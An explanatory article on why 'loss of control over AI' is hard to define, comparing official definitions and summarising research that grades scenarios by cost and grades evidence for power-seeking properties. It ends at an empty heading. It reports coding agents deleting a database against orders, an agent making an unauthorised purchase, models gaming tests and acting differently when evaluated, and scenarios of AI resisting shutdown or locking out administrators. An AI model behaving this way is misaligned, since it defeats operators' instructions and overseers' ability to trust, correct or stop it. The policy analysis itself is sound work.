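# Loss of Control over AI: Why It Is Hard to Define and Explain, and How a Systems Framing Helps

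## What "loss of control over AI" refers to

Loss of control over AI is an umbrella term for humans becoming unable to direct, correct or stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to steer the outcomes they care about once those systems are in use. Governments, AI companies and researchers now plan for this risk but disagree about how much the term covers. Some apply it to a program that ignores an instruction, while others reserve it for events from which humanity might never recover.

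Oliver Sourbut modelled loss-of-control risk in 2024 at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), he writes that, in his experience, many people find it intuitive at a very abstract level that humans could lose control of systems smarter than themselves. Beyond that level, he finds the idea slippery, hard to analyse and hard to communicate. Analysis and communication are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. An analyst has to know what to look for in a particular company or machine, whereas a minister or a newspaper reader has to know what kind of event the term describes. Sourbut proposes borrowing from safety engineering, above all from Nancy Leveson's book of the same title, and treating loss of control as a process that unfolds in the institutions around an AI system as well as in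 the system itself.

### The basic terms

Related terms are easier to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Most of today's models learn to do this from data instead of following rules written by hand. An AI system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat interface. The difference matters for control because people can often change the system without changing the model, for example by taking away a tool or a password.

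An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot can draft an email for the user to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also send the email, read the reply and book a train.

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the objectives that its developers or users intend. A system that pursues other objectives is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. First, the developer may give the system a goal that only approximates the real one. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent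 ignored it and went to the old spot. A system can become misaligned in either way without malice or consciousness. Misalignment is always relative to someone's intentions, and Bengio and colleagues note that these may be the intentions of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole, depending on the context.

Oversight means watching what an AI system does and being able to intervene. It makes misalignment different from loss of control, because a misaligned system may do little harm if somebody notices in time and switches it off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, argue that loss of control could also happen without misalignment. Even if researchers solved alignment, they argue, ordinary malfunctions would still occur now and then, and one of these could set off a loss of control if the system had enough access and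 authority at the time.

### Three uses of "control"

In most writing on the subject, "control" means control of a particular AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt the system when it acts in unwanted ways. An engineer has this kind of control over an agent if she can change its instructions and shut it down.

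In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think that this leaves out what people want control for. They focus on control over outcomes, such as a reliable supply of food, products that work, and friendships worth having. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Control over the things around us is useful to the extent that it gets us what we need, and it may not be enough on its own.

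People can lose either kind of control without losing the other. Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also hold that people can lose that control even if no AI system gains control of anything, because enough disruption can cause the loss. They observe that much of the literature implies that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, but that it is not always clear how this would happen concretely. This criticism is fair, because getting from "nobody can stop this agent" to "we can no longer run our own affairs" requires an argument about what the agent can reach, how long it can keep going, and what people could do without it.

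The distinction also helps with an objection that Chin and colleagues report from Lee in 2021, that we cannot lose control because we never had it. The objection has some force when applied to the general course of society, which nobody directs now, but much less against the claim that an operator who could stop an agent yesterday cannot stop it today.

Third, "AI control" is the name of a research programme on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Bengio and colleagues still call this programme nascent.

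### From an ignored instruction to a lost future

Events described as loss of control vary enormously in size. Stix and colleagues cite a case from 2025 near the low end, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live records a service depends on, despite explicit instructions to make no changes. The user had failed to direct the agent, and in that sense had lost control of it, but regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues class events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain as "Deviation", and they doubt that every definition of loss of control would include the database case.

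Above this they place "Bounded" loss of control, which covers great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost. Published scenarios of this kind include failures of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics and large-scale war. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. The group estimated the cost of the twelve scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough to price, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Even the lowest estimate is far more than the cost of a deleted database. The most common real-life examples are therefore much less severe than the scenarios researchers write about, although both are called loss of control.

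Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if control is impossible to regain, the outcome may range from a dystopian society to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would last indefinitely.

The events differ in how they begin as well as in size. Gruetzemacher calls a case adversarial when an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, and accidental when humans lose control for structural reasons. For example, several AI systems might compete for resources so fast that they drain an energy supply or a financial market before anyone can step in. Or people might depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills or the capacity for collective decision-making needed to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish between active and passive loss of control, where the passive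 kind comes from over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society.

Popular images cover only a small part of this range. The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *Q&A* (2026) warns against the Hollywood version, in which the incident happens overnight and red lights blink. It applies Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly," to loss of control.

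This makes it hard to say how likely "loss of control" is without specifying which event is meant. Two people can give very different probabilities because they have different events in mind, even if they agree on how likely each event is. An AI system has already deleted a database against orders, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about the extreme outcomes. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

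### How the phrase reached policy

Gruetzemacher traces the worry about losing control over machines to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The machines in the novel never take control, but Alan Turing referred to it in the only text where he raised that possibility, which was not published until 1996, long after his death.

The first careful argument about control in this line of thought comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, Wiener (1960) argued that people may not always be able to interfere with a machine they have made. He offered modest evidence from programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these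 programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that they had to that extent already escaped their makers' fully effective control.

Wiener allowed that people can perhaps understand any machine's behavior sooner or later, but they may do so only after the machine has finished. Human control works by feedback, in which a person sees what is happening and acts on it. The power to stop a machine is therefore little use to someone who does not know when to stop it. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no sense of where the body is, so he cannot stand. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

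Wiener therefore concluded that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a learning machine that trains for nuclear war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but sacrifices national survival.

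Wiener worried about whether people could interfere in time and whether they had given the machine the right purpose, and he thought the second worry urgent because of the first. Later literature focused mainly on purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "The control problem", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave his *Human Compatible* (2019) the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell's problem, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, is how to make sure that very capable AI systems dependably do what people intend and what is good for them. That is nearly a description of alignment, and Gruetzemacher treats "the control problem" as another name for it. Readers who come from these books will take "loss of control" to mean that a machine has the wrong goals, while engineers are more likely to think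 of an operator whose controls no longer work.

Governments adopted the language in November 2023, when the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI Safety Summit listed "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI. In 2025 the phrase "loss of control" itself entered law and official guidance, and Stix and colleagues give three examples. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier AI (the most capable current systems) must identify and report. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) treats it as a systemic risk for companies to assess and mitigate. In the United States Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

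By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had given loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. But official attention remains uneven. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on other dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

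Stix and colleagues suspect that the term is recent. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and most did not use it, even though many described events that would fit. The suspicion is plausible and agrees with the dates above, but the count is weak evidence for it because they deliberately chose works on a wide range of AI threats, and there was no particular reason for the term to appear in some of them.

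"Loss of control" is a recent term that has spread through legislation faster than people have settled its meaning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) still aimed to provide a more structured framework for discussing the subject. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher remarked that there was no general agreement on a definition. Stix and colleagues warn that, without one, officials may raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control and may miss the early signs of actual loss of control.

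Chin and colleagues make the more basic complaint that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. In their view, anyone who makes a claim about it has to specify what is lost and by whom. In the case of the deleted database, the user lost some records and, briefly, the ability to direct one agent, while the rest of the world lost nothing. Wiener's factory owner lost his business, although he could have stopped his machine on any day of those six months. One group may also be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. For example, a company may be able to halt its agents whenever it likes, while the people who have come to depend on those agents may have no say.

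## Why definitions of loss of control disagree

Any definition of loss of control has to specify who loses what, and how badly. The official definitions differ on these points, partly because they were written for different purposes. Some were written to tell companies which risks to assess, and others to summarise the science or help governments prepare for an emergency.

### The official wordings

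The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control in terms of human abilities, covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller version given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definition sets no minimum for the damage or for how long people lose the ability.

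The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation, but its definition has changed between editions. In the 2025 edition, loss of control meant that one or more general-purpose AI systems had come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the first half but requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Works from 2025 quote the older phrase, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses it, so two writers who both appeal to an international consensus may be using different definitions.

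In a 2025 RAND Corporation report on emergency preparedness, quoted by Stix and colleagues, Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people's oversight is too weak to hold back a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously, and the consequences are unintended and may be catastrophic. This definition combines a failure of oversight with its result.

The longest definition is in the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, loss of control occurs when an AI system does any one of seven things:

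- acts against the instructions or programming of its human designers or operators
- departs from rules they have established
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

On a natural reading, the condition about harming humanity applies only to the last item. A system could then meet the definition by disobeying an instruction without harming anyone.

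California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss of control, so how broadly the term is defined affects what they have to tell the authorities.

Stix and colleagues focus on the EU Code and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report because broad groups of technical and policy experts revised both texts over several rounds. They expected the resulting texts to reflect a range of views. The two definitions still conflict, which suggests that more consultation alone would not produce agreement.

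### How capable the system has to be

Some researchers think loss of control can occur only once AI systems become more intelligent than humans. Others refer specifically to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report by Harris and colleagues, describes a future system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine", without specifying how capable.

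Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that AI far less capable than superintelligence can cause people to lose some control. By their definition, the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The relevant abilities include hiding its behaviour from oversight, planning and acting autonomously in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at the levels that loss of control would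 require.

If a definition of loss of control requires a high level of capability, someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will conclude that loss of control is impossible too, and may never ask what a weaker system could do with access to a power grid. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources for itself. How capable a system must be for loss of control to occur therefore depends on where people deploy it, and a definition that fixes the level hides this.

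### What people lose, and which people

RAND's definition is about oversight, and the evaluation organisation METR has likewise written of AI systems operating beyond human oversight. The EU Code's definition is about the ability to direct, modify or shut down a system. The difference is unclear enough that two surveys of the literature classify the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in opposite ways. Stix and colleagues list it among the works that refer to losing control, whereas Chin and colleagues list it among those that refer to losing oversight.

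The distinction matters in practice. Suppose an office stops reading the logs of an agent that would still halt on command. The office is no longer overseeing the agent, but it still has the abilities that the EU Code names. It may well lose something important later, because it will not know when to use those abilities. Conversely, engineers may watch every step of a system they cannot stop.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses a definition based on prediction as well as steering. It comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who in 2020 distinguished four kinds of control:

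- Under explicit control, a system follows direct orders.
- Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them.
- Under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. (Yampolskiy calls this "aligned" control.)
- Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe, because a system that takes orders literally can do damage, and that full delegation already amounts to losing control. Developers have to work somewhere in between. If they let a system interpret requests more freely, it can avoid the harm of literal obedience, but its behaviour becomes harder to predict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* counts it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

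Predictability is a demanding standard for control. A developer may be unable to predict what an agent will do next and still be able to switch it off. If unpredictability alone counted as loss of control, most useful agents would already be partly out of control, because people use them for tasks whose steps they do not want to work out themselves.

The definitions also differ on whose control matters. The 2026 study treats Yampolskiy's kinds of control as a matter for developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill refers to designers and operators, and the International AI Safety Report refers to anyone. If a thief copies a model and the copy obeys the thief perfectly, the developer can no longer direct or shut down that copy, but the thief still controls it. This would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, even though the public may be in serious danger.

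Companies' own policies also differ. Chin and colleagues report that Meta focuses on ways it could lose the ability to understand and oversee its systems, while Google DeepMind looks at whether models could undermine human control. xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk and measures tendencies that might make it worse, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Companies have reason to look at things they can test, but they can learn little from a low deception score about whether their staff could stop a system in time.

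### Whether people can recover

The EU Code does not require the loss to be lasting. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path" to regaining control, but Stix and colleagues point out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control only with extreme difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 wording includes cases where recovery is extremely costly.

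Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording because it covers only events that could be catastrophic or worse. He then treats its two cases separately. When recovery is extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. They can only try to prevent cases where recovery is impossible, because no response plan would help.

Whether recovery is possible depends partly on preparation. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests that large power plants keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. With these controls, an AI system that would otherwise be impossible to dislodge might only be very expensive to dislodge. The same behaviour by the same system could therefore fall on either side of his line, depending on what people had built beforehand.

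Defining loss of control by the cost of recovery is useful for planning for a disaster, but it makes one harder to recognise, because an official watching the early hours of an incident may not know what recovery will cost. Bengio and colleagues also don't say how much counts as "extremely costly". It is easier to check whether a system can be shut down, because someone can try to do it.

### Passive, gradual and deliberate losses

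The definitions also differ over passive loss of control. People may hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have done so, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report recognises both active and passive loss of control, but its section on loss of control covers only the active kind. It puts the passive kind in a footnote and discusses similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus counts it as loss of control both when people passively cede control and when a system undermines it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is narrower than either. It covers only active loss that no human intended, and only in systems that seek power. The reason it gives is that a system which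 resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

Such an exclusion can be reasonable in a single study, because researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model disables a monitor but cannot easily test whether a civil service will lose the ability to do its job. The exclusion becomes dangerous if readers assume the study covers the whole problem. A government that prepared only for active loss of control could overlook the gradual disempowerment that other researchers fear most.

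Passive losses tend to be slow, but an active system might also undermine control over months, so speed is a separate distinction. Most official definitions do not mention it. In IST's February 2026 definition, models diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The divergence can start slowly, but control is lost only when the operator can no longer do this. Stix and colleagues think that point may be hard to identify. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which people might already be on a path to disaster before any damage appears.

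Writers also use "intentional" in two ways, to refer either to a person's intentions or to the AI system's. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might direct an AI system to undermine control out of malice, because they think less human control would be good, or because they have become attached to a system and want to free it from restrictions. The Singapore Consensus describes how people might also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Gruetzemacher instead refers to the AI system's intentions when he separates adversarial from accidental cases.

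The two meanings are independent. An AI system might scheme against its developers even though they never wanted it to, or a saboteur might release a program that has no aims of its own. RAND's reference to "unintended" consequences poorly describes the second case, because the saboteur intends the consequences.

Gruetzemacher uses his version of the distinction to match responses to each kind of incident. Breaking the connection between several AI systems may end an accidental spiral between them, so automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange, could work. An adversarial system would adapt to each countermeasure, so he proposes a planned series of escalating steps instead. He admits that telling the two apart during an incident is an important problem he has not addressed.

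### A harm, or a hazard that leads to harm

Safety engineers distinguish between a loss, which is harm that stakeholders will not accept, and a hazard, which is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Failed brakes in a car are a hazard, and a resulting crash is a loss. It is not obvious whether loss of control over AI is a hazard or a loss.

People usually treat loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* gives the example of a person whose well-being depends on a system that humanity no longer controls. That person may be perfectly well today, but the situation is dangerous. The paper also reports a different view from Gomez, who in 2025 counted loss of control as a psychological harm in its own right, which people should prevent whatever else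 follows.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also counts losing control as a loss, but for a more commercial reason. It lists six outcomes that AI developers and their executives would find unacceptable. One is losing human agency or control over the company's own infrastructure or codebase. Others are losses of revenue, reputation and intellectual property.

Definitions differ partly because people disagree about whose losses count. A company would consider losing control of its own code bad in itself, but a member of the public who has never heard of the company will want to know what might happen next. Analysts can serve either, but they should decide which before they start, because someone who treats loss of control as the final harm may never ask what it leads to.

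The official definitions also differ on whether loss of control includes the harm that results. The EU Code refers to risks *from* humans losing an ability, which makes the loss a source of harm rather than the harm itself. RAND's definition includes the consequences, which makes it easier to explain why loss of control matters. But it may exclude an AI system that is no longer under human control and has not yet hurt anyone, which is when a warning would be most useful.

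### One deleted database, several verdicts

The coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 is a useful test of definitions of loss of control because the facts are simple. The agent acted against its instructions, and people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues think a broad reading of the EU Code would cover this case, because the user could not "reliably direct" the agent. The same reading would cover an agent that cheats on a test to get a high score, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as buying goods.

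This reading depends on the word "or". People who "lose the ability to direct, modify, or shut down" a model might have lost any one of those abilities or all three. In everyday English, someone who has lost the ability to walk or talk can usually do neither. If the Code's definition requires the loss of all three abilities, it excludes the database case, because the user could still stop the agent. The definition also uses the word "reliably" without specifying how often an instruction may fail before direction stops being reliable.

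Stix and colleagues themselves reject the broad reading for two reasons. First, the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. One deleted database is unlikely to meet these conditions. Second, they argue that published scenarios of loss of control describe far larger events. The first argument is much stronger, because European officials may not have had such scenarios in mind.

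Both editions of the International AI Safety Report exclude the case. It doesn't meet the 2025 edition's standard because there was a clear path to regaining control, and it doesn't meet the 2026 edition's because recovery was neither extremely costly nor impossible. Bengio and colleagues explicitly separate loss of control from unintended behavior in present-day systems, which they discuss as a problem of reliability.

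| Definition | What goes wrong | Further condition | Does it cover the deleted database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Significant impact on the EU market, as for all systemic risks in the Code | Yes on a broad reading, no if the further condition applies |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
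| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control | No clear path to regaining control | No |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Probably not |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An AI system does any one of seven things, such as acting against instructions | Harm to humanity, for the last of the seven only | Yes |
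| IST | A model diverges from authorised constraints | The operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes | Arguable |

Whether the case meets the IST definition is arguable, because the operator could not prevent the deletion while it was happening but could prevent further damage afterwards. The case most clearly meets the bill's definition, which is a reason to worry about that definition. If every program that acts against instructions is a case of loss of control, an official who counts cases will find many and learn little about the ones that matter.

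### Why other industries do not settle it

Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity all used the phrase "loss of control" before AI researchers did, so Stix and colleagues checked whether a definition from one of those fields could be used for AI. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a vehicle rotates away from its driver's intended path. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal information, and in the pharmaceutical sector, that an infection has spread uncontrollably.

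The meaning of "loss of control" often varies within a single industry too. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flightpath or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. Nuclear regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction, such as the one at Chernobyl, and for radioactive material whose licensed owner no longer knows where it is.

Stix and colleagues conclude that these definitions are of limited use for AI, and add that other sectors have not had to account for a technology that might itself drive the loss of control. This is a fair objection to copying those sectors' definitions, but a weaker one to borrowing their methods, since many AI incidents may not involve a system resisting control.

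Other industries' loose use of the phrase may also matter less. An air-accident investigator and a nuclear inspector can use different meanings because they never have to classify the same event, whereas people who write rules for AI do, and those events often involve the same companies.

### Grading events by size

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control, so they searched the 130 works they reviewed for scenarios. A scenario was a passage that either told a detailed story of how an outcome came about or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

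They then asked whether each scenario had enough detail for them to estimate its economic cost, and only 12 did. For six of these they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

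The group wanted to classify each scenario by its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing anything further and stopping the process it has already started. Doing one may not achieve the other. If an AI system helped to release a dangerous virus, for example, people could switch the system off and still face a pandemic. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

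To put numbers on the plot, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The scale is logarithmic, so that events of very different sizes fit on it. A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, or about 10^14.74 dollars, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points.

The lower boundary comes from thresholds that the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners set in 2011 for how costly an event had to be to count as national-level. The threshold was $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15, which is 62% of 14.74, so the boundary is a score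 of 62, and events below it are classed as Deviation.

Bounded loss of control lies between that line and an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this category. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The four extinction scenarios make up Strict loss of control, which no later action could undo.

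### What the scale cannot show

The plot's severity and persistence scores are based on the same dollar estimate, because Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to work out a separate cost for persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line.

Two events that cost the same occupy the same point on the plot, even if one is mild and persistent and the other is severe and brief. The first might be a program that copies itself across millions of computers, slows each of them slightly and proves impossible to remove. The second might be an AI system that blacks out a large region for an hour and then stops. A government would want to respond to these events quite differently.

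Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. They accept that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for the scenarios they plotted. That may be true of extinction, which is permanent and as severe as an outcome can be. The evidence about blackouts shows that duration contributes to cost, but not that duration can be inferred from cost, because a short event can be expensive for other reasons.

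The plot's shape has already misled readers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes Bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, but Stix and colleagues describe Bounded events as difficult to contain, and their data don't separate severity from persistence. An event with low severity and high persistence, like the self-copying program, has no obvious place among the three degrees.

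Another problem is that none of the 12 plotted scenarios falls in Deviation, the lowest degree, so the plot does not show where its upper boundary should go. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, about nine points above the boundary. Because the scale is logarithmic, that gap means the scenario costs more than 20 times the $1.4 billion at the boundary. Stix and colleagues could have used the $100 million threshold instead, which scores about 54, without changing any scenario's category.

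They infer from the empty region of the plot that the term "loss of control" excludes events below the threshold, including the AI incidents of their day. In their favour, small events could have passed their test for inclusion, since an event had to fit only one of four definitions, at least two of which are broad. But they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, which are more likely to discuss pandemics than deleted files. The plot is therefore better evidence of which disasters these works describe than of what people mean by "loss of control".

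Stix and colleagues caution that economic impact is a tractable proxy that may be imperfect, and suggest that later work could measure effects on health or well-being. They suspect that extinction makes up a third of the plotted scenarios partly because its cost is easy to calculate. Where a scenario's location was unclear, they assumed it took place in the United States. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, which excludes many of the slow and passive cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of the work for policymakers, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

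Names for different degrees of loss of control are useful even if the numerical boundaries between them are imprecise. If an agent buys groceries without permission, an official can call it a Deviation and need not alert the national emergency services. The official can make that judgement without knowing whether the boundary belongs at $100 million or $1.4 billion, because the groceries cost far less than either. As Apollo Research argues, different degrees call for different legal duties and responses.

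Two-thirds of the scenarios detailed enough to grade describe disasters that people could eventually contain, so the subject is less about extinction than many people think. Governments already have some experience of managing disasters such as blackouts, epidemics and financial crises.

Stix and colleagues do not want officials to ignore the smallest events, because they think some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse and that an incident can cascade from one degree to the next. The damage an incident does is a poor guide to whether it is a warning of this kind. An agent that deletes a valuable database through a simple error may do more damage than one that quietly switches off its own monitoring and then does nothing else, but the second incident is probably more worrying.

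## Why the evidence is hard to gather and to read

Nobody can estimate the likelihood of severe loss of control by counting past cases, as an insurer does with floods, because none has happened. When engineers lack past accidents to count, they can sometimes test the parts of a machine and calculate how often the whole will fail. That works badly here because the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, and a disaster would probably take many steps, each uncertain in its own way. Unlike a machine part, an AI system may also behave differently because someone is testing it.

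Bengio and colleagues describe further gaps. Researchers have few threat models, which are detailed accounts of how the harm would come about. They do not know how capable a model has to be before governments should require safeguards, and several capabilities may combine in ways nobody understands. There is still too little evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's models would lead to a loss of control.

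In experiments, some models have been able to tell a test from real use, and some have cheated on tests and learned to hide their plans to do so. Such behavior makes other test results harder to trust. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes September 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. A good test result may therefore make a model look safer than it is, and a bad result can make it look more dangerous than it is if the researchers built a scenario that left it little choice.

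### Grading the evidence for eight properties

Risto Uuk and colleagues set out to grade this evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took eight properties from published accounts of how an AI system might seek power and escape control, and chose 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies tested for more than one property, which gave 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the authors independently scored every pair on three questions:

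- Construct validity: does the test measure the property at all? A model that recognises a question from a public benchmark may simply have memorised it.
- Content validity: does the test cover the whole property, or only a narrow part?
- External validity: would the result hold in real use?

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the majority decided. A study with at least two "reasonable" scores counted as strong evidence and made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found against it. A study with mostly "proceed with caution" scores made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

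The group then judged each property by the best evidence, provided most of the evidence pointed the same way. If weak evidence was about evenly split, the verdict was "speculative". The group also worked out what stricter and more generous raters might have concluded.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter to more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting autonomously towards goals) | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
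| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that works in training but is the wrong one) | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion (changing people's minds) | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used for training) | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
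| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (causing false beliefs to bring about some outcome) | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

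Uuk and colleagues summarise their eight verdicts by calling loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They did not calculate a combined score, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact.

### What "weakly plausible" means

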